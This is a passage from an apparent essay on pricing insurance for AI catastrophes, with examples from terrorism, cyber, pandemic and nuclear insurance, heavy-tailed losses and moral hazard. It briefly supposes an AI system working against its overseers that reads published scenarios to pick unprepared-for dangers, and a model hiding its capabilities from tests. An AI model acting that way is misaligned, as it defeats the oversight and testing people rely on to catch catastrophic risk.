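Suppose three large AI-assisted frauds have happened in ten years and cost $2 billion each on average, which is $0.6 billion a year. Underwriters also judge that the hospital attack has a 1 in 100 chance each year and would cost $50 billion, and that an engineered virus has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $1 trillion. These add $0.5 billion and $1 billion, bringing the expected loss to $2.1 billion a year. An analyst who relied more on experience and gave the imagined disasters a fifth of their weight would arrive at $0.9 billion.

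The paper's first result is a general formula for that $1.2 billion gap. The estimate of the analyst who does not speculate is lower by the expected loss from the imagined events, multiplied by the share of that loss the analyst overlooks. The formula follows from subtraction and measures the difference between two estimates, not the error in either. If the underwriters had overestimated the virus's probability tenfold, the true figure would be $1.2 billion, and the analyst who ignored most of the imagined events would have been closer to it.

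An analyst who does not speculate also underestimates how widely losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, before other people have thought of the same dangers, and it is worth continuing as long as the benefits of another round exceed its costs. The paper counts ideas for prevention among these benefits, and they would be valuable even if the loss estimates were poor.

The mathematics depends on several assumptions that may fail for AI. One is that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, but underwriters who share models and training are likely to share mistakes. Another is that disasters arrive independently, though Carpenter and colleagues concede that real attacks tend to cluster after someone discovers a new weakness. The formulas are also unclear about how to combine several stories of the same kind, since the paper adds them in one line and averages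 them in another. With ten stories, adding is right if they describe different attacks and averaging is right if they are guesses about the same attack, so choosing the wrong method would make the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

Carpenter and colleagues expect the split between writers and underwriters to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters can give a lurid story odds close to zero. This works only if the odds fall at least as fast as the damage grows, so a story with ten times the damage must get a tenth of the odds or less. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters behave this way but offer no evidence. The 1993 survey gives some reason for doubt. When 1% was only a best estimate, the actuaries set a price that would have been fair for an 11% chance. People may respond more calmly when asked for odds than when asked for a price, and an inexpensive trial could settle the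 question.

Publishing the stories is also risky, because a terrorist could learn from them. An AI system working against its overseers could learn which dangers they had prepared for and choose another. The paper suggests keeping some stories secret, although this would mean less scrutiny from outsiders.

### The Treasury's yearly disaster

Carpenter and colleagues take their model from an exercise the US government already runs. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002, the government shares very large terrorism losses with private insurers. Each year the Treasury sends insurers a compulsory questionnaire, called a "data call", that includes an imaginary attack.

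The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The blast equals 10 tons of TNT and hits eleven data centres and an electricity substation. Insurers must assume complete destruction within 100 metres, 50% property damage out to 300 metres and 25% out to 500. At the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, and the last quarter after a week. Each insurer must choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it most.

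The insurer then works out its total loss under the policies it has sold and divides that loss among policyholders, itself, its reinsurers and the government. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and regulatory fines. An AI version would have to include lawsuits, since much of the harm from AI would lead to liability claims.

The previous year's scenario was an attack in Newark, New Jersey. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the insurers that responded would have faced about $1.5 billion of claims, with the government paying $281 million. In another year's scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026). The choice of scenario can therefore change the estimated loss more than a hundredfold.

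The form has no question about how likely the attack is. The Treasury wants to know who would pay, which doesn't depend on the odds. But nobody can calculate an expected loss without them, so the exercise supplies only half of what dark speculation requires.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit want the government to run a similar exercise for AI. They say the terrorism program spends $4–7 million a year and gets responses from at least 90% of relevant insurers. By their account, more than 700 insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in comparable exercises at Lloyd's of London in 2023. They accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and could trigger other catastrophes, which would make it much harder to model than one explosion in Virginia. But they argue that insurers already know how to estimate losses from consequences such as a pandemic or a failed power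 grid, whatever part AI played in causing them.

They also argue that underwriting would give less weight to the least plausible disasters. The present form doesn't allow this, because it gives insurers nowhere to record that they find a scenario absurd. An AI version would have to ask for odds, ideally from each insurer separately, so that the government could see how much they disagreed. Their other argument is that terrorism looked uninsurable in late 2001 but now has a thriving insurance market. That is weaker evidence for the exercise, because the government also promised to pay most of the losses above a threshold.

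### From a scenario to a premium

Lloyd's, working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Lloyd's (2023) modelled a cyber attack on a major payments system, and Lloyd's (2024) modelled a new human pandemic, each at three levels of severity.

| | Cyber attack on payments | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over five years, if it happens | $3.5 trillion | $13.6 trillion |
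| Range from mildest to most extreme | $2.2–16 trillion | $7.3–41.7 trillion |
| Loss multiplied by probability | $140 billion | $396 billion |

These figures measure lost economic output around the world, not the price of insuring against it. Most of that loss is uninsured. A shop that loses a week's sales counts towards the total whether or not it has insurance. The figures also include nothing for the capital an insurer would have to hold. Lloyd's describes the scenarios as a way to think about plausible futures, not as predictions.

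Even the last row is ambiguous, because the odds Lloyd's gives for five years may be yearly. Lloyd's gives the three versions of the cyber attack a combined chance of about 3.9% over five years, which makes the expected loss roughly $28 billion a year. But it labels the mildest version, with a five-year chance of 3.32%, a "1 in 30-year" event, and an event that happens on average once in 30 years would have a 16% chance of happening in five. Its glossary also gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. If the odds are yearly, the expected loss is $140 billion a year, five times as much.

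Insurers can price such a scenario once a contract fixes what they would pay. Suppose they together promise to pay $175 billion, or 5% of the average loss, if the cyber attack happens. If they must set aside the whole sum, the capital costs $8.75 billion a year at the five-point cost of capital used earlier. Adding the expected payout brings the annual premium to about $10.1 billion with five-year odds, or $15.6 billion with yearly odds. The fivefold difference in probability raises the premium by about half. Either premium would exceed the roughly $9 billion that all cyber insurance worldwide brought in during 2022.

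### When the largest losses dominate

Disagreement about the size of the worst events is harder to contain. Losses from many kinds of disaster have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses are rare but much more common than a bell curve would imply. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is $1 billion, the chance that an event costs more than $x billion is x^(−α), where α is the tail index and a lower α means a heavier tail. Lowering α from 1.2 to 0.8 raises the share of events that cost more than $100 billion from about 1 in 250 to about 1 in 40.

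Suppose such events occur once in 20 years and an insurer pays no more than c billion for each. For any α other than 1, the expected yearly loss in billions is

0.05 × [1 + (1 − c^(1−α)) / (α − 1)]

| Cap on each loss | Expected yearly loss, tail index 1.2 | Expected yearly loss, tail index 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.20 billion | 1.4 |
| $100 billion | $0.20 billion | $0.43 billion | 2.1 |
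| $10 trillion | $0.26 billion | $1.4 billion | 5.3 |
| None | $0.30 billion | Infinite | Infinite |

Insurers could hardly learn from experience which of the two columns is right. They would need about 25 events to distinguish a tail index of 1.2 from one of 0.8 with reasonable confidence, and at one event every 20 years, that would take 500 years.

With a policy limit, the insurer does not have to wait. If it caps its payment at $100 billion and sets that amount aside, the capital costs $5 billion a year, and the premium is $5.20 billion under one assumption and $5.43 billion under the other. The two prices differ by 4%, because the limit excludes the losses on which the models differ. Victims or governments still bear those losses. If the worst event would cost $10 trillion and the tail index is 0.8, more than two thirds of the expected loss lies above the insurer's limit.

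The infinite entry in the table is also a problem for dark speculation, which assumes that the average loss is finite. With a tail index of 0.8 and no cap, the average cost of the imagined events would never converge, and would tend to keep rising as the writers thought of worse stories.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate policy faces a problem of this kind. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2008) starts from the fact that scientists do not know how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Even if temperatures followed a bell curve, an analyst unsure of its width would have to average over many widths, including very large ones, and that average has a heavier tail than any single bell curve. More data narrow the range but never remove the heavy tail. Weitzman also assumed, as economists commonly do, that each further loss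 hurts more, without limit, as people approach destitution. Together, the heavy tail and this assumption make society's expected loss unbounded, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can no longer be applied. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail must be fat enough and people's dread of destitution strong enough. If the worst possible outcome is finitely bad, the expected loss is finite too. *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem* traces the infinite result to a mathematical approximation and a ban on passing wealth between generations. With both removed, the price of insurance is infinite only in a trivial case. *Testing the dismal theorem* looked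 for heavy enough tails in three widely used climate models. Two did not support the theorem, and the third supported it mainly when the distant future was given a lot of weight.

Nordhaus's objection refutes the claim that the expected loss must be infinite. It is weaker against the more modest claim that the expected loss depends on where the analyst sets the cap. In the table, raising the cap from $100 billion to $10 trillion more than triples the expected loss when the tail index is 0.8, and no data can show where the cap belongs. An insurer's contract sets the cap, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe has no contract to set one.

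### Tests in place of claims

Underwriters can test AI systems, which they cannot do with earthquakes. Developers already publish scores on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks used to compare models. But in June 2026 Gallagher Re argued that these scores are unfit for underwriting. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Insurers need to know how a model fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems would fail together. Developers also increasingly shape models around the tests, which inflates the scores and can make the models more alike, and so more likely to fail together.

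Trout and colleagues agree that benchmarks are too imprecise for pricing a particular system, but they think other tests can substitute for missing claims data. Performance evaluations run the customer's own system on the tasks it will do and count its mistakes, to estimate how often it will fail. In red teaming, testers try to make the system do as much damage as they can, which suggests how bad a loss could get. Records of how heavily a company uses its AI would show how many chances it has to fail. Unlike claims from previous years, the results describe the system as it is now, and insurers can use them to distinguish two products built on the same underlying model. Trout's employer sells insurance tied to such tests.

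This reply is convincing for everyday losses. If a customer-service agent gives wrong refunds in 1 of every 200 test conversations, an underwriter can multiply that rate by the number of conversations and the average refund. Catastrophes are much harder to price this way because testers would have to find failures that almost never happen. Like years without a catastrophe, tests without a failure don't show that the risk is zero. A system that passes 3,000 tests without a dangerous failure could still have one in every 1,000 uses. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million clean, realistic tests. Carpenter and colleagues add that tests may miss dangers in a model that hides what it can do.

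Trout and colleagues offer a schematic price formula that multiplies severity, probability and exposure by factors for the system's design, its industry and accumulation risk, then adds a profit margin. If the accumulation factor stays fixed, a customer that halves its probability of loss halves its premium. That is reasonable for separate refund errors. For a catastrophe, most of the premium pays for capital, so halving the probability cut the price by only 8% in the earlier example of $100 million of cover. The formula would therefore give too large a discount for safety on catastrophic risks, where safety matters most, unless the insurer recalculated the accumulation factor each time. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this factor is the most uncertain part of the price.

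All of these tests require access to the model. Gallagher Re's main example was Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. Pocock warned that if independent evaluators cannot examine such models, insurers will charge for uncertainty instead of risk. The interviews in the 1993 study suggest a worse outcome, in which reinsurers decline to quote at all. Trout and colleagues recommend lower premiums for customers that give testers deeper access. A business that rents a model could earn that discount by giving testers access to its own system, but only the developer could give them access to the model itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is fairly encouraging about how closely prices built from scenarios and expert judgement match actual losses from cyber catastrophes.

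## How insurers have priced rare disasters so far

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* bases its favourable view of insurers' pricing on the records of cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism insurance. Its author is Cristian Trout of the AI insurance company AIUC, which he says did not fund the research.

Trout judges prices mainly by the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. The rest of the premium has to cover running costs, capital and profit, so insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40–60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests that they charged too much. He concludes that insurers price a risk competently once they have recognised it, even when its odds are uncertain, but fail ruinously on risks that never occurred to them. If he is right, insurers should be able to price AI catastrophes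 competently, since every large insurer has now heard of them.

### Cyber attacks

In 2017 the Russian government released NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries. According to Bateman's study for the Carnegie Endowment, it caused about $10 billion of damage. Insurers' share was about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers had an excellent year.

| Year | US cyber loss ratio | Main event |
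|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | NotPetya and WannaCry attacks |
| 2018 | 35.3% | No attack on that scale |
| 2019 | 44.6% | No attack on that scale |
| 2020 | 66.9% | Surge in ransomware |
| 2021 | 66.4% | Ransomware claims stay high |
| 2024 | 48.7% | CrowdStrike outage |
| 2025 | 53.0% | More claims from third parties |

The figures up to 2021 come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, and appear together in Dale Peterson's *Don't Cry for the Cyber Insurance Industry* (2022). The last two come from the rating agency AM Best, as reported in Mixides's *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (2026). NAIC's figures are averages for the twenty largest insurers, while AM Best's cover the whole market.

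Most of the insured loss from NotPetya fell outside cyber insurance. Trout takes the low ratio in 2017 as a sign that insurers had successfully priced in such attacks, but the ratio leaves out most of that loss. *NotPetya insured loss could creep 30%+ as tail develops* (Gallin, 2019) reports that Property Claim Services, which tracks insured catastrophes, attributed about 85% of the loss to property policies that did not mention cyber attacks. An earlier estimate from the same firm, in Artemis' *Silent cyber in Petya loss shows need for dead cat trades*, put cyber policies' share at just over $300 million. US cyber premiums in 2017 were $1.89 billion, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021). If US cyber policies had covered the whole $3 billion loss, NotPetya alone would have cost about 160% of the year's premiums.

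NotPetya is therefore better evidence about silent cover than about cyber pricing. Property insurers had charged nothing for the risk, and many then refused to pay. The drug company Merck had $1.75 billion of property cover, but most of its 30 insurers and reinsurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded (Insurance Journal, *Cyber Lessons for the Insurance Industry Continue Three Years After NotPetya*, 2020). Merck did not reach a settlement with its insurers until January 2024.

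A surge in losses fell on cyber insurers in 2020 and 2021. NAIC found that loss ratios among the twenty largest ranged from 24.6% to 114.1% in 2020. Trout counts this as a failure to foresee the pandemic, because the sudden move to remote work left companies easier to attack. AM Best also links the surge to remote work. But the claims were for ransomware, which cyber insurers knew well and sold cover against. The large WannaCry attack of 2017 was ransomware too. Cyber insurers therefore mispriced a risk they already recognised, even if the pandemic made it far more common.

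Cyber insurers' loss ratios have fallen, and the American Academy of Actuaries puts the average for 2022–2024 at 40–50%. Premiums remain above their earlier levels, although Trout also argues that the trouble passed with the pandemic and that both measures have returned to where they were. US cyber premiums averaged about $680 per policy in 2019 and $1,620 in 2024, based on premium totals and policy counts in NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), though some of the increase may reflect larger policies. Swiss Re Institute's *Cyber insurance* (2022) reports that insurers raised prices, lowered limits for particular kinds of loss and added exclusions, and that in some industries the most cover a company could buy fell from $10 million to $5 million. Insurers can evidently correct a price after two bad years if neither year ruins them.

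In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout quotes estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses, or 3–10% of the nearly $15 billion in premiums that cyber insurers collected worldwide that year. The outage was too small to test how insurers price catastrophes. US cyber insurance prices still fell in the last quarter of 2024.

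Cyber insurance prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), even though the loss ratio had risen for two years. Third-party claims, which take longer to settle, are up by about 30%, so recent policies may end up costing insurers more than it now appears. Competition can evidently push down the price of a risk that every seller recognises. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, written for bank and insurance supervisors, find it unclear whether insurers charge too much or too little for cyber risk.

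### Pandemics

Life insurers knew before COVID-19 that a pandemic would cost them money. They use past epidemics and models of how diseases spread to estimate how many extra deaths a pandemic would cause, and the EU's Solvency II rules require them to hold capital for a pandemic year. Trout reports that they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Their losses were smaller than they might have been because COVID-19 killed mostly older people, who tend to have less life cover than working parents do.

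Business-interruption insurers, which replace a company's income when it has to close, took heavy losses during the Covid-19 pandemic. They usually pay claims for a fire or flood at one site, and they had not expected governments to close whole economies for months. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that the wording did not. A better model of the virus would not have helped them much, because they had misjudged how governments would respond and how judges would read the contracts.

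The industry as a whole had recognised the risk of pandemics, and many insurance groups sell both life and property cover, but the knowledge hadn't reached the people who wrote the business policies. Insurers face the same problem with AI if a specialist team studies catastrophic misuse while colleagues renew hospital and property policies that don't mention it.

### Reactor accidents

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a pool of insurers that covers nuclear operators' liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government helps with larger losses. Trout reports that the pool has been profitable and that its members have kept a growing share of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. He cites a report on the Act by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that drew on ANI's own experts. He takes this record as a sign that the members have grown more confident in their underwriting,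 despite having very few losses to learn from.

Decades of profit might make insurers willing to keep more risk, whether or not they had estimated it correctly. They have been more cautious about increasing the amount of cover they offer. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is not much higher than in 1957. ANI's profits are also weak evidence that its prices are accurate. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* describes it as the only pool that writes this cover, and a sole seller can overcharge for years without losing its customers.

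Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred the odds of a nuclear accident from insurance premiums. It found that insurers were assuming serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 reactor-years, while the latest study for the government at the time estimated once every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

Inferring an insurer's estimate of risk from its premium can mislead, however, because the premium includes a risk load, and Trout does not say whether the study removed it. Suppose an insurer accepted the government's estimate of 1 in 20,000 and had to set aside all of the $100 million it promised. It would charge $5,000 for the expected loss and, at the cost of capital used earlier, $5 million for the capital. Anyone who treated the whole premium as expected loss would conclude that the insurer expected an accident every 20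 years.

Later experience also supports the lower estimate. US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981. At a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, about ten reactors would have suffered core damage, and none has. The insurers' estimate may still have been right in 1981 and for a few years after, then become increasingly out of date as operators and regulators made many changes following the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An estimate for an AI model would go out of date much faster, because developers replace their models within months.

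### Terrorism before and after September 2001

Before 11 September 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout notes that earlier attacks, some costing hundreds of millions of dollars, had not changed this. The 11 September attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion out of about $80 billion of damage, making them the most expensive event in insurance history up to then.

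Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for less cover. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover. A single event should not change a well-founded estimate that much, so the earlier price was probably based on very little evidence. The later price may have reflected a shortage of capital as much as new information, because claims had used up reserves just as demand for cover rose.

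Insurers have since learned more about pricing terrorism risk. Specialist firms now sell models of terrorist attacks, and Trout cites evidence that prices differ between industries according to their risk. Underwriters doubt the models but think they are better than nothing.

### Recognising a risk and charging for it

Trout treats the September 11 attacks as a risk that insurers entirely failed to foresee, but Warren Buffett told shareholders that he had seen the danger beforehand, "but I didn’t convert thought into action" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Earnings Hit by Sept. 11th* (2002)). His company, Berkshire Hathaway, owned the reinsurer General Re, which lost $2.4 billion in the attacks (Insurance Journal's *Buffett and ‘The Noah Rule’* (2002)). People often overestimate what they foresaw, but Buffett had little to gain from this memory, since it made him look negligent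 instead of unlucky.

An insurer can therefore recognise a risk and still cover it for free. No customer asks to pay more, competitors include the same cover for nothing, and in most years the insurer loses nothing by doing so. Ransomware was also a known risk in 2020, and insurers charged too little to cover it. Life insurers did better with pandemics, partly because regulators required them to hold capital against one, so they could not ignore the risk.

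Trout's distinction is also easier to apply after a loss than before it, because an observer can then infer from how well insurers did whether they had recognised the risk or failed to foresee some part of it. The four records support the narrower claim that insurers have coped best where they named a danger in the contract, charged for it and limited what they would pay. Insurers have done none of this in most policies that might have to pay for an AI catastrophe, because those policies cover AI silently, neither naming nor excluding it.

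### What quiet years can show

Profits in a line of insurance that has not had a catastrophe show that premiums were high enough for ordinary claims, but they show very little about whether premiums were high enough for a catastrophe. In 2000, for example, terrorism cover would have looked sound even though insurers charged nothing for it.

Cyber insurance has the same problem. Trout quotes an estimate by the insurer Coalition that a cyber event of a severity expected once in 250 years would cost US insurers $30 billion, about three years' premiums. At those odds, the event adds $120 million to the average year's claims, or 1.2% of the $9.8 billion in premiums that NAIC counted for 2023. If it is really a 1-in-25-year event, it adds $1.2 billion, or 12%, so insurers that report a 50% loss ratio in years without the event would have a long-run average of 62%.

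US cyber insurers have reported their results since 2015, according to AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report*. That record is too short to distinguish an annual risk of 1 in 250 from one of 1 in 25, since eleven years without a disaster are only one and a half times as likely at the lower rate. Swiss Re Institute raised the same concern about 2021, when loss ratios had levelled off but were still high after it allowed for a systemic loss that had not yet happened. Currat and colleagues reported in June 2026 that no such loss had happened yet.

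Exclusions and limits have also protected insurers from the worst losses, as Trout acknowledges. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and failures of infrastructure such as power grids. Since NotPetya, Lloyd's has told its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks as well, so a similar attack might now cost cyber insurers even less. Such exclusions are a reasonable way to keep an insurer solvent, but they mean that its loss ratio measures only the part of the risk it agreed to carry. Currat and colleagues estimate that about 1% of the world's cyber losses are insured.

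### Pricing each client

An insurer can meet its target loss ratio and still charge every customer the wrong price. Suppose half of its clients are careful, with expected claims of $2,000 a year, and half are careless, with expected claims of $8,000. If everyone pays $10,000, the loss ratio is 50%, in the middle of the usual target range. Charging careful clients $4,000 and careless clients $16,000 would give the same ratio, but with prices that match the risk. Under the flat price, a careless client that improved would pay no less, and careful clients would have good reason to leave.

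Trout concedes that cyber insurers' overall results reveal little about how well they price individual policyholders. In NAIC's 2024 figures, loss ratios among the twenty largest insurers ranged from 9% to 96%. Luck in a single year could explain much of that spread, so it does not show which insurers chose or priced their clients better. Even careful underwriters have trouble seeing the risks a client takes on through its suppliers. Currat and colleagues note that insurers often rely on incomplete or self-reported information about these risks.

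Nuclear insurance has the best record of pricing rare disasters. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspects each site, gives it an engineering rating and can add a surcharge to the basic premium. The ratings tend to agree with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index that the nuclear industry compiles and usually keeps private. This shows that ANI's inspectors notice much the same things as other experts. It is harder to establish whether the worst-rated plants are more likely to melt down, because there have been too few accidents to compare.

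For long-term risk, the price each client pays matters more than the average price. A pool that charged every frontier developer the same premium might collect enough to pay victims, but it would give no developer a reason to become safer than the others.

### Where AI resembles these cases

AI shares some features with each of the four, and the table sets them beside the differences that affect pricing most.

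| Insurance | What AI has in common with it | What makes AI different |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A few suppliers serve many customers, attackers adapt, and older policies are silent | Cyber insurers received nearly 50,000 US claims in 2024 and can learn from the ordinary ones |
| Pandemic | Losses could cross borders and types of policy, and courts may decide who pays | Life insurers have long records of deaths in past epidemics |
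| Nuclear | A few companies create the risk, so an insurer could inspect each of them | Reactors change slowly, and the law settles who is liable |
| Terrorism | People may cause the harm on purpose, and many policies include the risk free of charge | A bomb damages one area, while a flaw in a model could be used everywhere |

A specialist insurer for frontier AI developers would most resemble a nuclear insurer, because it would have few clients and could study each one closely. However, it would lack settled liability law, and its clients' products would change between inspections. Insuring the many businesses that use AI would be more like cyber insurance, whose record suggests that insurers will learn to price frequent losses within a few years but remain unsure about a failure that hits everyone.

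Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks before any AI catastrophe has happened. With terrorism, insurers had included the cover without charging for it, and they excluded it only after paying $32.5 billion for the 2001 attacks. Insurers that succeed in excluding AI risks will avoid General Re's mistake, but victims of a first AI catastrophe could then lack much of the kind of insurance money that paid for the damage in 2001.

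## Whether insurance makes the insured more careful or less

Insurance would compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe, but through moral hazard it could also make the catastrophe more likely. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote in 1983 that the better people are insured against an event, the less incentive they have to avoid it. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue disagree with him in an article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, arguing that insurers can make people safer than they would be without insurance.

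How insurance affects a developer's care depends largely on how careful the developer would be without it. An uninsured company can be careless for the same reason as an insured one, because somebody else bears the loss. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, so any harm beyond the value of those assets costs it nothing. An essay in Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company that built it and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was even higher.

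### A $300 million precaution

Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, for which it would be fully liable. Spending $300 million a year would halve that chance and cut the expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the precaution is worth more to society than it costs. But an uninsured developer can lose only its $10 billion. Halving the chance of that loss saves it an expected $50 million a year, so it would not spend the $300 million.

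The table shows how insurance changes the developer's decision. It leaves out the insurer's charge for capital, which the precaution would not change if the insurer had to set aside the full limit.

| Cover | Yearly saving on premium | Yearly saving on the developer's own losses | Total | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| $2 billion, priced to its risk | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million | No |
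| $50 billion, priced to its risk | $250 million | $50 million | $300 million | It breaks even |
| $100 billion, priced to its risk | $500 million | None | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion at a fixed price | None | None | None | No |

A $2 billion limit, roughly the minimum that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests for compulsory cover, would make little difference here. The developer would still lose everything in the disaster, because the remaining $98 billion of claims would far exceed its assets. If other precautions could also halve the risk, insurance would change the developer's decision only on those costing between $50 million and $60 million a year. The insurer would gain too little to insist on more expensive ones. The $300 million precaution would save the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims but cost the developer $250 million after the savings on its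 own losses, so a rival insurer that waived the requirement would win the business.

A developer with $100 billion of cover priced to its risk would accept the precaution, but the cover would be very expensive. At the cost of capital used earlier, an insurer that set aside the full amount would charge $6 billion a year, or $5.5 billion with the precaution. No developer would buy this cover voluntarily when its own expected loss is only $100 million. Requiring the purchase could also close a business whose benefits exceeded its harm, because $5 billion of the $6 billion premium pays for capital and only $1 billion for expected damage.

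If the same cover came at a fixed price, the developer would gain nothing from taking precautions. This moral hazard would leave it with less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance.

The example simplifies what a company has to lose. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its assets. If those profits were worth $50 billion today, the developer would have $60 billion at stake and would break even on the precaution without insurance. But Evans and Gilpatric also find that a company in more danger from poor sales than from lawsuits takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest, because spending on safety makes commercial failure more likely. Studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with thin profit margins. A frontier developer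 could fit either description, because investors may expect enormous profits from it, but it may also be spending their money fast enough to run out.

Limited assets can also make safety slightly cheaper for a company. If a disaster bankrupts it, any money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims, so the company does not bear that cost. This is worth only $1.5 million a year to the developer in the example, because the disaster is so unlikely.

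### How insurers try to reduce losses

Trout combines these effects in a model that starts from the level of care that would be best for society. Companies often take less care than this because they have limited assets, are racing competitors, expect a government rescue or are run by overconfident founders. Insurance reduces their care further through moral hazard, but the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions increase it. Insurance makes a company safer overall only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard, and it can add little if the company was already careful enough.

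Trout concludes that insurance is most useful where a company could harm people who aren't its customers. A firm that injures its customers may lose sales, which gives it a reason to be careful even without liability. If attackers use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients can't take their business away from the model's developer, because they aren't its customers.

Insurers have commercial reasons to prevent losses. They pay for the accidents their policies cover, and an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can charge less than its rivals. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that insurers often understand a precaution better than the client does. A homeowner knows whether the house has sprinklers, but not how much they reduce the expected cost of a fire. An insurer can lower the premium to reflect that reduction and let the owner decide whether sprinklers are worth buying. A government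 that required sprinklers everywhere would also impose them on owners for whom they cost more than they save.

Some precautions protect other people too, and an insurer with many clients has more reason to pay for those than any one client does. US car insurers have often given a 20% discount to owners who install LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. The devices deter thieves in general, so the insurer also saves on cars without one. AI safety research could have the same kind of benefit if one insurer covered several developers.

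Insurers can make a precaution a condition of cover, inspect the client, or refuse to pay a client that lied on its application. Evidence from car insurance suggests that monitoring can work. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average and became 30% safer. He also cites a study that found strong evidence that car insurance itself creates moral hazard. Both results could be right, because most drivers are insured without such close monitoring.

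Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors, are the best-known sceptics about what they call the "regulation thesis". An insurer that only offsets the carelessness its own cover encouraged has not made anyone safer than they would have been without insurance. By Trout's account, they also argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in prevention, because an insurer that spends money making a client safer may then lose that client to a rival that can offer a lower premium, having not paid for the improvement. In Switzerland, insurers with a monopoly on buildings insurance invested more in reducing losses, which supports this argument. An AI developer with a choice of insurers might get a better price but less help with safety.

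Insurers also have less influence over harm that takes years to appear. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought costly lawsuits decades later, when a higher premium could no longer change what their employers had done. Underwriters may have an incentive to charge too little for such risks, because they can sell more policies now and leave the claims to their successors. If thieves copied an AI model this year and used it in attacks ten years later, raising the developer's premium after the attacks would be too late to prevent the theft.

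Insurance can change the behaviour of people who are not party to the policy. Kidnappers and ransomware gangs may prefer victims whose insurers will pay a ransom. Insurers in the main markets for kidnap cover have worked hard to limit this effect, partly because few firms sell it, according to Trout and other scholars.

*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) suggests that insurers have a conflict of interest. Each insurer gains in the short term when its own clients become safer, but the industry would have nothing to sell if risk disappeared. The paper mentions commentators who accuse insurers of trying to slow the arrival of self-driving cars. This motive seems weak for catastrophic AI risk, which most insurers would rather exclude than cover. The exclusions are a bigger obstacle to insurers making AI safer, because an insurer that has excluded a loss has no financial reason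 to prevent it. CSIS describes insurers as regulating AI by withdrawing coverage instead of setting standards.

### Leaking fuel tanks

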